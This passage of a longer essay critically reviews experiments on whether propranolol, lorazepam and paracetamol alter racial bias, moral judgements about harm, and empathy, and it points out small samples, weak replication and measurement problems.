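People on propranolol were somewhat faster at pairing black faces with good words, as one would hope if the drug reduced prejudice. But this accounts for only about a third of the reduction in the gap in response times. The rest came from slower responses when black faces were paired with bad words. Neither difference between the groups was significant on its own.

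The smaller gap can still be a real effect. Some people generally respond faster than others, and subtracting one of a person's response times from the other removes most of that variation, so a study can measure the gap more precisely than either time alone. Slower matching responses are also consistent with reduced aversion. If aversion makes it easier to pair black faces with bad words, a person who loses that aversion should pair them more slowly.

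But other explanations fit equally well. Response times on the matching pairings varied twice as much in the propranolol group as in the placebo group, so a few slow people may have raised the average. The drug might also have changed how people approached the test. Most people may race through the easy, matching pairings and slow down on the hard ones to avoid mistakes. If propranolol made them equally careful throughout, their matching responses would slow down and their scores would fall, without any change in how they felt about black people.

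Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption…*, describes an analysis of about 109,000 IAT sessions on 39 topics. The analysis suggests that scores depend more on people's conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. If so, even a reliable fall in IAT scores would be poor evidence that an emotion had weakened.

Terbeck and colleagues considered whether the drug had just made people mentally sluggish. They point out that it did not slow responses overall, that the volunteers did not report feeling more tired, and that beta-blockers do not impair performance on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. This is good evidence against general sluggishness, but it does not rule out a change in caution on the easier pairings.

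The researchers also did not measure the aversion itself. The volunteers rated how tense, angry, happy, sad, tired and alert they felt, and propranolol changed none of these ratings. Brief unease at a face might not show up in a general mood rating, but that leaves only the pulse and the IAT as evidence that the drug reduced it. In comments published by the Science Media Centre in 2012, the Cardiff psychologist Chris Chambers said that the drug might have altered implicit processes in general rather than racial attitudes. An IAT about flowers and insects would have been a useful check, because if propranolol had lowered that score too, its effect on the racial IAT would have had little to do with race.

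### The brain-imaging study

All six researchers from the 2012 study worked on a second experiment, this time with a brain scanner. In *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces*, Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2015) gave 40 white volunteers either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo. An hour later, the volunteers lay in the scanner, looked at photographs of unfamiliar black and white men, and judged whether each man was over 25. They took the IAT after the scan.

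The average score was 0.46 on propranolol and 0.81 on placebo. The difference was again in the predicted direction, but it was less than half as large as in 2012 and significant only on a one-tailed test. Such a test considers only differences in the direction the researchers expected, which halves the *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing. The one-tailed *p*-value was 0.04. A two-tailed test, which the team had used for the same comparison in 2012, would give about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The one-tailed test is defensible because the team had predicted the direction, but the result is too weak to provide the strong evidence the claim needed.

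Terbeck and colleagues suggest that looking at dozens of faces in the scanner may have affected the later test, and that blood levels of the drug were probably falling by then. Both explanations are plausible. Smaller effects would also be likely in the second study if chance exaggerated the effects in the first.

The scans did not support the idea of a dampened fear response, because the amygdala responded no differently to black and white faces. Propranolol did reduce activity in response to black faces in the fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise faces, and in the thalamus, which passes on sensory information. But the team had not singled out either region in advance, and activity in the fusiform gyrus did not correlate with IAT scores. They now proposed that the drug might affect how the brain sorts faces by race, which is different from making people less averse to a face.

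No independent group has published a replication of either experiment, so the evidence for propranolol comes from one research team and 76 young white volunteers. Replication matters here because striking results with the IAT have failed to replicate before. In 2015, researchers reported in *Science* that they had reduced people's implicit bias by playing sounds during a nap to remind them of training against stereotypes. Humiston and Wamsley (2019), in *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep*, repeated the procedure with 31 students and found no benefit, either straight after the nap or a week later. Their study was small, but it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

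### Would a lower score mean less discrimination?

Even if propranolol lowers IAT scores, a black defendant or job applicant benefits only if people whose scores drop then treat him better. Neither experiment gave the volunteers a chance to treat anyone well or badly.

In 2012 there was more reason for optimism. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a review by the test's inventor Anthony Greenwald and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements and bodily reactions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But that review included topics such as consumer choices. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2018), by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, combined 217 research reports on how people treat members of different groups and found an average of only about 0.10 for standard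 IATs. Results varied widely, and better-designed studies tended to find stronger relationships. Half the studies had 40 participants or fewer, which Kurdi and colleagues call "perhaps shockingly" low.

Even if the whole correlation of 0.10 were causal, lowering scores by one standard deviation would reduce discrimination by a tenth of a standard deviation. The 2012 experiment found a fall of 0.8 standard deviations in scores, which would reduce discrimination by 0.08, well short of the 0.2 that usually counts as a small effect. A trial would need roughly 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

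Propranolol lowered IAT scores but not stated prejudice, and stated attitudes seem to predict behaviour better. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton, 2025) combined 1,108 studies on many kinds of behaviour. It found that implicit and stated attitudes each had a small independent effect, but the effect of stated attitudes was larger.

For race, the best evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree run a study together. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, tested 2,114 white Americans on several laboratory measures of discrimination. Stated attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures such as the IAT explained about 2.5% more. The indirect measures may matter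 more for people with poor self-control or little wish to avoid prejudice, though the evidence for this was weaker. That possibility gives some support for treating biased people, but it doesn't apply to James, who knows about his bias and wants to be rid of it.

These are all correlations, so they don't show whether changing a person's score changes that person's behaviour. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) examined this directly in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, which covered 492 studies with 87,418 participants. In these studies, researchers had tried to shift scores on the IAT or similar tests, for example by showing people admirable members of a disliked group. Many procedures shifted scores, but the effects were usually below 0.3 standard deviations and probably exaggerated in the published studies. An effect of 0.8 from one capsule would be remarkably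 large by comparison.

Forscher and colleagues then tested whether the procedures improved behaviour by changing the scores, and found no evidence of this in the 63 samples with suitable data. They caution that unreliable measurements could have hidden a real connection, so the result doesn't prove that implicit bias has no influence on behaviour. But a fall in IAT scores is not enough to show that propranolol reduces discrimination, which would have to be measured directly.

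The procedures most like direct emotion modulation did particularly badly. Putting people in a good or bad mood had no clear effect on their scores, and none of those studies included a behavioural task. Propranolol could still be an exception, because dampening an alarm response is different from creating a mood. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers on the drug to choose between job applicants or recommend sentences in mock trials. They could also look for changes in real decisions among the many people who already take it, much as others have done for beta-blockers and violent crime.

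### "We should if we could, but we can't"

Terbeck does not recommend taking propranolol to become a better person. Terbeck and Francis (2018) subtitled their chapter, *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement*, "We Should If We Could, But We Can't". They explain that the experiments were meant to reveal how the brain produces social attitudes, not to find a moral enhancer.

Part of their case is that some people in the propranolol group may have been no less biased than before, even though the group's average fell. If the scores in 2012 followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the people on propranolol would still have scored above the placebo average. A judge who took the drug would have no easy way of knowing whether he was one of them.

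Terbeck and Francis also doubt that a handful of experiments can justify giving a drug to anyone for this purpose. They mention a group of possible anxiety drugs that researchers tested in more than 800 animal studies before trying them in people. A single dose also doesn't show what months of treatment would do. Some researchers have speculated that when patients take propranolol for aggression, the calming effect wears off while the slower pulse remains. If the same happened with racial bias, James's doctor could check his pulse and conclude that the drug was working after it had stopped reducing the bias that affected defendants.

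Terbeck and Francis put most weight on side effects. Douglas's argument assumed a drug without any, and they think such a drug will probably never exist, because the brain works through networks and each of its chemicals has more than one function. This answers the thought experiment well, but it doesn't settle the practical question, since people sensibly take medicines with side effects every day. Terbeck and Francis accept that the decision should depend on weighing the benefits against the harms. Propranolol's harms are fairly well known, and the Oxford team had to exclude volunteers with asthma, epilepsy or heart disease, but nobody has established that the drug has a moral benefit.

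Their last reason is that psychologists have no reliable way to measure morality. In one of their own studies, most people who read about the footbridge dilemma refused to push the man, but most people who faced it in virtual reality pushed him.

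## Lorazepam and the willingness to harm

Researchers usually use sacrificial dilemmas to test whether a drug changes what people think is right, although the answers are a poor guide to what people would do. The anxiety drug lorazepam made people more willing to approve of harming someone with their own hands, an undesirable effect for a moral enhancer. In the first experiment, it did so even when the harm was selfish.

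Lorazepam, sold as Ativan, is a benzodiazepine, a type of tranquilliser prescribed for anxiety. It binds to the brain's receptors for GABA, a chemical messenger that makes nerve cells less likely to fire, and strengthens GABA's effect. Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, cite imaging research in which lorazepam reduced activity in the amygdala and the insula while people processed emotional material, with larger reductions at higher doses. The insula helps people sense the state of their own bodies, including the stomach lurch that can come with fear. But GABA acts throughout the brain, so lorazepam also makes people sleepy and slow, and it is not a very selective way to dampen one emotion.

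### A dose of ruthlessness

Brain scans had suggested that emotional systems respond more strongly to stories about directly harming an innocent person than to stories about harm at a distance. In *A Dose of Ruthlessness*, Perkins, Leonard and colleagues (2013) investigated whether the emotion involved was anxiety. They tested how 1 mg and 2 mg of lorazepam affected the answers of 40 healthy volunteers, half of them men, to dilemmas involving direct harm, remote harm, or no moral content.

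The higher the dose, the more willing the volunteers were to endorse harming someone directly. Their answers to the other dilemmas did not change significantly. Lorazepam raised approval of direct harm both when it served the greater good, as in the footbridge dilemma, and when the motive was selfish, as it would be if a man pushed his boss off a roof because he was tired of being bullied. Perkins and colleagues concluded that anxiety holds people back from hurting others whatever the reason.

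The selfish stories matter most for moral enhancement because utilitarians and Kantians agree that the harm in them is wrong. If a drug makes people more willing to push the boss off the roof, it has made their judgement worse, whichever side is right about the trolley problem.

Sedation could also explain the result, since tired people may give careless answers. Perkins and colleagues found that lorazepam slowed decisions equally in all three types of dilemma, which suggests that sleepiness did not affect responses to the stories about direct harm more than the others. But this doesn't rule out sedation, because a drowsy person could slow down equally on every story and still think less about the ones that need the most thought.

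### Smaller doses in Taiwan

Martinez and colleagues ran two further experiments in Taiwan with 0.5 mg, half the lower dose that Perkins's team used. Both were double-blind crossover trials, in which each person takes the drug on one day and a placebo on another. Comparing people with themselves requires fewer participants than comparing two separate groups. In every moral story, the harm would save more people than it hurt, so the experiments could not provide evidence about selfish harm. The only evidence for that result is still one study of 40 people.

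In some of the hands-on stories, the victim would die whatever happened. In one, a faulty helicopter will crash and kill everyone aboard, including a patient, unless somebody lightens the load by throwing the patient out. In other stories, the victim would have lived if left alone, like the man on the footbridge. Martinez and colleagues call the first kind of harm inevitable and the second evitable.

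In the first experiment, 41 participants read the stories in the first person and answered yes or no when asked whether the act was permissible. In the second, 31 new participants read more neutrally worded versions and answered whether each act was permissible for other people and whether it was permissible for themselves. The table shows how often participants approved.

| | Placebo | Lorazepam | *p* |
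|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Hands-on harm, all stories | 33.6% | 40.3% | 0.007 |
| Hands-on, victim would have lived | 22.6% | 28.2% | 0.044 |
| Hands-on, victim would die anyway | 48.9% | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Indirect harm | 63.9% | 48.3% | 0.069 |
| **Second experiment, "for you"** | | | |
| All stories | 39.9% | 48.1% | 0.031 |
| Hands-on, victim would have lived | 23.1% | 28.0% | 0.149 |
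| Hands-on, victim would die anyway | 52.4% | 55.7% | 0.557 |
| Indirect harm | 44.0% | 60.7% | 0.139 |
| **Second experiment, "for other people"** | | | |
| All stories | 51.0% | 52.5% | 0.638 |

The first experiment seems to confirm the 2013 result. Approval of hands-on harm rose by 6.7 percentage points, and it rose whether or not the victim could have lived. Each person read ten hands-on stories on each day, so participants approved of the harm in an average of about 0.67 more stories.

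However, approval of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, fell by almost 16 points. This fall just missed statistical significance, but it cancelled out the rise. Across all fifteen moral stories, the average participant approved of about 6.6 sacrifices on placebo and 6.4 on lorazepam. Saying that the drug made these people more utilitarian would be misleading, because a utilitarian would also approve of flipping the switch.

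In the second experiment, approval of indirect harm rose by almost 17 points when the question was about the participants themselves. Two thirds of the overall rise in the "for you" answers came from the indirect-harm stories, which lorazepam was not supposed to affect. Approval did not change significantly for either type of hands-on harm taken separately. The second experiment therefore did not reproduce the main pattern of the first, although Martinez and colleagues say that the two converge.

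Its main finding was that lorazepam narrowed the gap between answers to the two questions. On placebo, people were about 11 points stricter with themselves than with others. On lorazepam the gap was about 4 points, and the change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033). Martinez and colleagues describe this as an effect on moral choice rather than moral judgement. But both questions asked what is permissible, and nobody had to choose anything, so in this report's terms both answers are judgements.

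Lorazepam may have made people more consistent, which a defender of the drug could count in its favor. Most moral theories, Kant's included, hold everybody to the same rules, so if an act is permissible for a stranger in my position, it should be permissible for me. But people can also become consistent by holding strangers to the stricter standard they apply to themselves, and lorazepam didn't have that effect.

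These results all come from small samples and many comparisons. The team reports 13 comparisons between lorazepam and placebo across the two experiments. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is somewhat different. The team also did not preregister either study (publish its plan beforehand), so readers can't check which comparisons it originally intended to make. The result for all hands-on harm is the most trustworthy, because it has the lowest *p*-value and Perkins's team had already reported the same result.

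*Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (Martinez, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 0.5 mg dose in a larger group of 81 people. Participants watched short animations of one person hurting or helping another and rated each from −7 (very blameworthy) to 7 (very praiseworthy). The average rating for hurting was −5.1 on placebo and −5.2 on lorazepam, and for helping it was 4.5 on both. Sensitivity to injustice did not change significantly either. The discussion section describes a trend towards less concern about injustice to others on lorazepam, but the reported averages show more concern on lorazepam (4.34) than on placebo (4.23).

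Martinez and colleagues also report that people with high scores on the placebo day tended to score lower on lorazepam, and infer that the drug affects some people more than others. But anyone who scores unusually high on one day is likely to score closer to average on the other, with or without a drug. On the study's test of implicit moral attitudes, scores on the two days were almost unrelated, and that alone would produce a pattern as strong as the one they found.

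This study does not contradict the earlier ones, because it used no sacrificial dilemmas. It suggests that people on a low dose of lorazepam still think it is wrong to hurt someone for no good reason. That is reassuring after Perkins's result for selfish harm, though Perkins used doses two to four times as high.

### Propranolol has the opposite effect

Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013) expected propranolol to make people more willing to approve of harm, as it should if calming people has that effect. In their experiment, reported in *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, 40 volunteers took either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo and then read 20 dilemmas, 15 of them about hands-on harm. In one, villagers are hiding in the cellar of a house that enemy soldiers are searching, and a parent must smother a crying baby or let the soldiers find and kill everyone, including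 the baby. The volunteers rated from 0 to 5 how acceptable the act was, and whether they would do it.

People on propranolol rated hands-on harm as less acceptable than people on placebo did (*d* = 0.72, *p* = 0.04). The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of indirect harm or in their willingness to carry out the act. Terbeck and colleagues suggest that willingness may already have been too low to fall much further, because most people were reluctant to do such things even when they thought them acceptable.

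The team favors the explanation that propranolol made people more averse to harming others. Propranolol reduces aggression in patients, and the antidepressant citalopram, which has also been linked to lower aggression, seems to shift answers to dilemmas in the same direction. But the experiment did not measure aggression, which is an unlikely motive for students answering trolley dilemmas. People who would push the man off the footbridge want to save the five workers, and few of them can be angry with him.

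Another possibility is that propranolol makes losses matter less to people. Someone who barely distinguishes one death from five has little reason to kill one person to save five. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of drugs that act on the body's stress systems and found tentative evidence that propranolol reduces sensitivity to losses. Terbeck and colleagues had already rejected this explanation, because indifference to numbers should have affected responses to the indirect dilemmas too. Their argument is sound in principle, but with only five indirect dilemmas and 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

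Propranolol may also have made people think less. The placebo group spent 7.5 seconds on decisions about hands-on harm and 6.4 on those about indirect harm, while the propranolol group spent about 6.5 seconds on each. People on propranolol also chose the undecided middle of the scale 29% of the time, compared with 41% on placebo. Terbeck and colleagues think that a stronger aversion to harm made the decision easier. But people could instead have settled for their first reaction because they deliberated less.

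The two drugs may differ because they dampen different things. Propranolol slowed the volunteers' hearts but didn't change how they rated their own mood, while lorazepam treats anxiety itself. If people refuse to push because they dread the guilt they would feel afterwards, and this dread doesn't depend on a racing heart, then lorazepam could weaken their refusal while propranolol had no effect on it. This would explain why propranolol doesn't raise approval of harm, but not why it lowers it.

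Chance could explain this result. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.1 to 1.4, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. As in the 2012 experiment on racial bias, nobody tested the volunteers before they took the capsule, so the propranolol group may have already contained more people who object to pushing. These volunteers also took a test of attitudes to other groups, apparently the one that produced the 2012 finding. If so, a single chance imbalance between the drug and placebo groups could have distorted both results.

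Later evidence hasn't strengthened the case. In *Psychopharmacology of moral and social judgments*, a doctoral thesis, Terbeck (2012) also tested reboxetine, a drug that increases noradrenaline. If blocking noradrenaline makes people less willing to approve of harm, increasing it might make them more willing, but reboxetine did not have this effect. Terbeck suggests that only the beta receptors matter, which is possible because reboxetine also stimulates other receptors. In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues gave 90 young adults 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo and asked them to judge everyday wrongs such as lying and bizarre ones such as sex with a corpse. The drug had no direct effect on how immoral they thought these acts were. Gray's team did not use sacrificial dilemmas, so the 2013 result still hasn't been properly replicated.

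The experiments also used different questions. Terbeck and Francis note that the same person can answer "is it acceptable?" and "would you do it?" differently. Propranolol changed answers to the first question but not the second, while lorazepam, in the second Taiwanese experiment, changed what people thought permissible for themselves but not for others. Nobody can be confident that the two drugs have opposite effects until someone gives both to the same people with the same stories.

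### Does reasoning produce the utilitarian answer?

Terbeck's team expected the wrong result because they had started from the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to this theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a quick, effortless and unconscious reaction against it. Slower, conscious reasoning then favours pushing because it would save more lives, but this seldom overcomes the first reaction, so most people refuse. The thought of flipping a switch triggers a much weaker reaction, or none, so people usually follow their reasoning.

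Greene's early brain scans fit this account. As Terbeck and Francis describe them, hands-on dilemmas were more strongly associated with activity in regions involved in emotion, and indirect dilemmas with activity in regions involved in working memory. When people approved of hands-on harm, areas associated with self-control were active, as if those people were overriding a reaction. People with damage to the prefrontal regions that help generate emotion also approve of hands-on harm more often.

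The theory matters for moral enhancement because it makes lorazepam look better. If people refuse to push because of a crude emotional alarm, and are willing to push because they have thought carefully, then a drug that quietens the alarm lets them think clearly. The alarm would start to resemble one of Douglas's counter-moral emotions. This conclusion holds only if reasoning produces the utilitarian answer.

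Researchers can test this by making reasoning harder or easier. They ask people to memorise a string of letters while judging a dilemma, hurry them, tire them out first, or tell them to think carefully. If Greene is right, people who can reason freely should give more utilitarian answers. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 such studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The average effect, on a scale equivalent to *d*, was 0.06 in the predicted direction and not quite significant (*p* = 0.057). At that size, only about 52% of the people with more opportunity to reason would score above the average of the others.

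Greene has argued that only hands-on dilemmas are a fair test, but the effect was even smaller, at 0.03, in studies that used only those dilemmas. The published literature also seems to lack small studies with unfavourable results. When Rehren corrected for this with one standard method, the effect fell to −0.02. Another method gave −0.11, which would mean that reasoning makes people less utilitarian, though that method tends to overcorrect.

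A defender of the theory could reply that holding a few letters in mind does little to stop people from reasoning. This reply has some merit. About half of the results came from studies that had checked whether their technique worked, and where the check succeeded, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant (*p* = 0.039). But that effect is far too small to explain why most people would flip the switch and only about half would push.

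Rehren's analysis concerns the reasoning half of the theory, and the other half may be true even if that half is wrong. Martinez and colleagues describe an experiment in which mild anxiety made people rate the sacrifice as morally worse in both trolley cases. In *Anticipatory stress interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Starcke, Ludwig and Brand also link stress to fewer utilitarian answers. Lorazepam had the opposite effect. However, stress can distract people as well as frighten them, and Rehren counts several stress experiments among the tests of reasoning.

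Perkins's selfish stories are a better test of what lorazepam does. The drug raised approval both for harm that saves lives and for the murder of an annoying boss. If it had only made reasoning easier, approval should have risen just for the harm that saves lives, since careful thought wouldn't favor the murder. Lorazepam seems to have weakened a general reluctance to hurt people without improving anyone's grasp of when hurting them might be justified.

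### Two ways to say yes

The standard scoring cannot separate those two changes, because it has only one number to work with. Rehren describes a method that produces two. Participants judge ordinary sacrificial dilemmas along with others in which the harm does more damage than it prevents, such as killing a man to stop a trolley from breaking some windows. From their answers, researchers calculate:

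*U* = share of pointless harms rejected − share of useful harms rejected

*D* = share of useful harms rejected ÷ (1 − *U*)

*U* measures how far a person's answers depend on the consequences, and *D* how far they reflect an objection to doing harm as such. Suppose a woman on placebo rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 60% of the useful ones. Her *U* is 0.30 and her *D* is 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or 0.86. On a drug, she rejects 80% of the pointless harms and 50% of the useful ones. She would count as more utilitarian under the usual scoring, because she now approves of 50% of the useful harms instead of 40%. But her *U* is still 0.30, so she cares no more about saving lives than before. The only change is in her *D*, which has fallen to 0.71.

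The 2013 and 2024 lorazepam experiments did not use this method, but Perkins's findings resemble those for the invented woman, except that selfish stories take the place of the pointless ones.

Research on personality gives more reason for suspicion. In 2011, the psychologists Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their scores on personality tests. Those who approved of more sacrifices tended to score higher for psychopathic traits, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and a sense that life is meaningless. Bartels and Pizarro observed that if utilitarian answers are correct, the people who make the fewest moral mistakes have characters that most of us would call immoral.

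A utilitarian need not find this embarrassing, since a cold person can reach the right answer. But utilitarianism requires much more than a willingness to sacrifice strangers, because counting everyone equally also means giving up a great deal for people one will never meet. In 2015 the philosopher Guy Kahane, who had also worked on the propranolol experiments, and several colleagues looked for this impartial concern in people who approved of sacrifices and did not find it. People who gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas gave less to charity, identified less with humanity as a whole, and were more lenient about clear wrongdoing in business. Their answers were also not associated with believing that people ought to help distant strangers in need or make sacrifices themselves.

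These are correlations between people, and they can't show what a pill does to any one person. Approving of throwing the patient out of the helicopter doesn't turn a nurse into a psychopath. But the research does undermine the inference from "this drug increases utilitarian answers" to "this drug increases concern for the greater good". Martinez and colleagues accept this point and decline to say that lorazepam makes people ruthless, since sacrificial dilemmas leave out impartial concern. For the same reason, nobody can conclude from these dilemmas that it makes people benevolent.

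They also mention a less flattering explanation, that benzodiazepines may blunt empathy. If so, a person on lorazepam might approve of the sacrifice because she cares less about the man on the bridge, without caring any more about the five workers.

### Whether more utilitarian answers could be an improvement

Utilitarians are right that reluctance to harm can cost lives. In the helicopter, the patient loses only a few minutes of life by being sacrificed, and everyone else gains decades. Someone too anxious to act shows little respect for the patient, who dies either way. Many people who reject pushing the man off the footbridge could accept this, and approval of harm to victims who would die anyway rose by ten points in the first Taiwanese experiment. Anxiety about one's own future guilt seems a bad reason to let a crew die. Martinez and colleagues suggest that lorazepam may work partly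 by reducing this dread, because people who sacrifice someone cannot know beforehand how guilty they will feel.

But lorazepam also raised approval of harm when the victim would otherwise have lived. Kantians will say this is the error to fear, since the man on the footbridge has a claim not to be used to stop the trolley, and that claim does not weaken when the person behind him feels calmer. They would probably prefer propranolol, which led volunteers to stricter judgements. But those volunteers seem to have deliberated less, so a Kantian who cares about the reasons behind an act has little reason to welcome the result.

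Utilitarians should also be wary of lorazepam. They judge a disposition by all its consequences, and hardly anyone will ever face a runaway trolley. But people do get chances to hurt someone for bad reasons, such as during a quarrel over a parking space or when a toddler won't stop screaming. A strong reluctance to use force prevents far more harm in those situations than it causes in footbridge cases. If Perkins's result for selfish harm is correct, a utilitarian should want most people to keep their anxiety about hurting others.

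A drug would more plausibly count as a moral enhancement if it raised approval of sacrifices that save lives, left approval of selfish harm unchanged, and made people more willing to give up something of their own for strangers. Lorazepam raised approval of selfish harm in the only experiment that measured it, and none of these experiments tested whether volunteers would give up something of their own.

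## Paracetamol, empathy and partiality

Like lorazepam, paracetamol may weaken people's concern for others, but it is sold in supermarkets without a prescription. It relieves headaches and lowers fevers, and Americans know it as acetaminophen or by the brand name Tylenol. *Acetaminophen influences social and economic trust* (Roberts, Krajbich and Way, 2019) reports that about 23% of Americans take it in any given week. In 2016, three psychologists at Ohio State University reported that one ordinary dose left students less moved by other people's pain. Some critics think empathy makes people unfair. If they are right, having less of it might sometimes be an improvement, though few people would want that effect from a moral enhancer.

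### Why a painkiller might weaken empathy

Two brain regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, become more active both when people see a hot probe burn somebody else's hand and when it burns their own. Tully and Petrinovic (2016), in *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*, describe a theory of "shared representations", which holds that empathy relies on neural processes similar to those behind first-hand experience. If so, a father who winces as a nurse puts a needle into his daughter's arm is partly using the system that registers his own pain. Paracetamol reduces activity in both regions when people feel physical or emotional pain, so it might also weaken his response to hers.

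Brain scans cannot settle whether the theory is right, because the smallest area a scanner can distinguish contains many nerve cells, and the father's own pain might activate different cells in that area than his daughter's pain does. A painkiller offers a better test. If one process produces both experiences, a drug that weakens one should weaken the other.

### What the students felt

The Ohio psychologists, Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way, ran two double-blind experiments in which students drank either 1,000 mg of paracetamol (the amount in two ordinary tablets) or a placebo. An hour later, 80 students in the first experiment read short stories about people who had, for instance, caught their fingers in a door or lost their father. They rated each person's pain and their own distress. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' distress at physical injuries averaged 2.15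 on paracetamol and 2.75 on placebo.

The second experiment, with 114 students, added a measure of empathic concern, meaning feelings such as sympathy and compassion for the sufferer. The students also listened to unpleasant blasts of noise and imagined somebody else hearing them. They then watched a computer game in which two players stopped throwing the ball to a third. The students believed that all three players were fellow participants.

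Across the two experiments, paracetamol reduced personal distress by 0.47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.72). It reduced empathic concern, which only the second experiment measured, by 0.45 (0.13 to 0.76). It had a smaller, inconsistent effect (0.23) on how much pain the students thought the other person was in. Students who took paracetamol mostly still recognised that somebody was suffering, but felt less distress and concern about it.

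The 114 students had also read four cheerful stories, including one about a marriage proposal and one about a pay rise. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) reported that paracetamol reduced the students' pleasure at this good news and their warm feelings towards the people in the stories. Each effect was about 0.65 standard deviations, larger than the effects on empathy for pain. This counts against the idea that paracetamol weakens empathy by dulling a pain system, since joy at a friend's engagement involves no pain. Mischkowski and colleagues suggest that the insula supports awareness of all emotions, pleasant or not. If so, paracetamol seems to dampen emotions generally, with little selectivity.

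The team rejected the possibility that paracetamol simply made students give lower ratings, because it did not significantly reduce their empathy for the two players who kept the ball to themselves. But students on placebo already rated their concern for those players at about 1.1 on a scale that starts at 1, so the ratings could hardly have been lower. The drug did not change students' general mood, which is better evidence that it affected something more specific.

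### Ten years of follow-up

No other laboratory appears to have repeated either experiment, so the direct evidence comes from 194 students at one university. The closest support comes from studies in Vienna, where researchers give people a dummy pill and persuade them that it is a powerful painkiller. In several of these studies, people who believed this felt less pain themselves and were less troubled by another person's pain. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, acknowledge that these studies all come from their own laboratory and have yet to be independently replicated.

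Other versions of the experiment have not found this effect. The Vienna group's *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports that a dummy painkilling gel on one hand did not reduce people's empathy for pictures of painful things happening to someone else's matching hand. *Another’s pain in my brain*, by Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues (2021), likewise found no evidence that a placebo painkiller affects the sensory part of empathy. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, from a Chinese team, did find a reduction in a sensory area, the posterior insula. The null results are mainly evidence against the idea that people simulate another person's injury in the matching part of their own body. A drug that acts on the whole brain could still make them care less about the injury.

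Braunstein's team tried to remove the influence of belief by giving 35 people naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the body's own painkilling chemicals, and telling them that the pill would improve a brain scan. The team expected them to feel more pain and more empathy. Instead, they rated electric shocks as less painful (*d* = 0.43) and felt less bad when another person seemed to receive them (*d* = 0.36). Naltrexone had no significant effect on how long people could keep a hand in cold water. The theory predicts that pain and empathy will change together, and they did, but the team cannot explain why the drug reduced pain, so it is hard to count the result as a clear success for the theory.

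### Did anyone help less?

A person who feels less may still do as much for others. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 90 people, half of whom took a dummy painkiller. Each participant believed that someone in another room was about to receive six painful shocks. They could spare that person between one and five of the shocks by squeezing a handgrip at 30% to 70% of their full strength, and they made 75 such choices.

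The dummy pill reduced helping only when a squeeze would spare the other person a single shock. When it would spare more, the groups did not differ significantly. People who had taken the pill also squeezed about 2% less hard when they did help, though this difference appeared in only one of two analyses. Being unwilling to work to reduce six shocks to five hardly makes someone callous. The two groups also reported the same empathy, so the experiment does not show that a loss of empathy caused the drop in helping. Hartmann and colleagues did find a link between empathy and helping across individuals, but they had not planned that analysis.

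Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers replaced participants who doubted the painkiller, who could only be in the group given the pill. This may have left that group more suggestible than the other, although the two scored similarly on personality questionnaires.

Roberts, Krajbich and Way tested paracetamol using the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of real money with a stranger who has no say. They found no evidence that the drug changed how much people gave away. This is reassuring, but the stranger is not in any pain, so the game hardly tests whether paracetamol makes people ignore suffering.

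Roberts and colleagues' main experiments, with 767 participants, tested trust. An investor could send money to a partner, the experimenters quadrupled it, and the partner chose how much to return. In three of the experiments, paracetamol did not change the average investment, but it weakened the link between the return investors expected and the amount they sent. In two larger ones, which told investors how generous each partner had supposedly been before, that effect disappeared and people on paracetamol invested slightly more (*p* = 0.067). Yet in a national survey of 3,410 Americans, people who took more paracetamol trusted their neighbours less. The researchers point out that distrustful or lonely people may take more painkillers. These results are too inconsistent to show whether the drug makes people more or less trusting.

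*A pill as a quick solution* (Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 940 people, mostly young women in Austria and Germany, and found that how often they took paracetamol was unrelated to their reported empathy or helpfulness. People who took painkillers casually described themselves as slightly less helpful, with a correlation of −0.16, but this may reflect personality more than the drugs' effects. More than half of the participants had taken no paracetamol in the previous three months. The body also clears a dose within a day, so a survey about people's general character would miss an effect that lasts only a few hours.

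### The case against empathy

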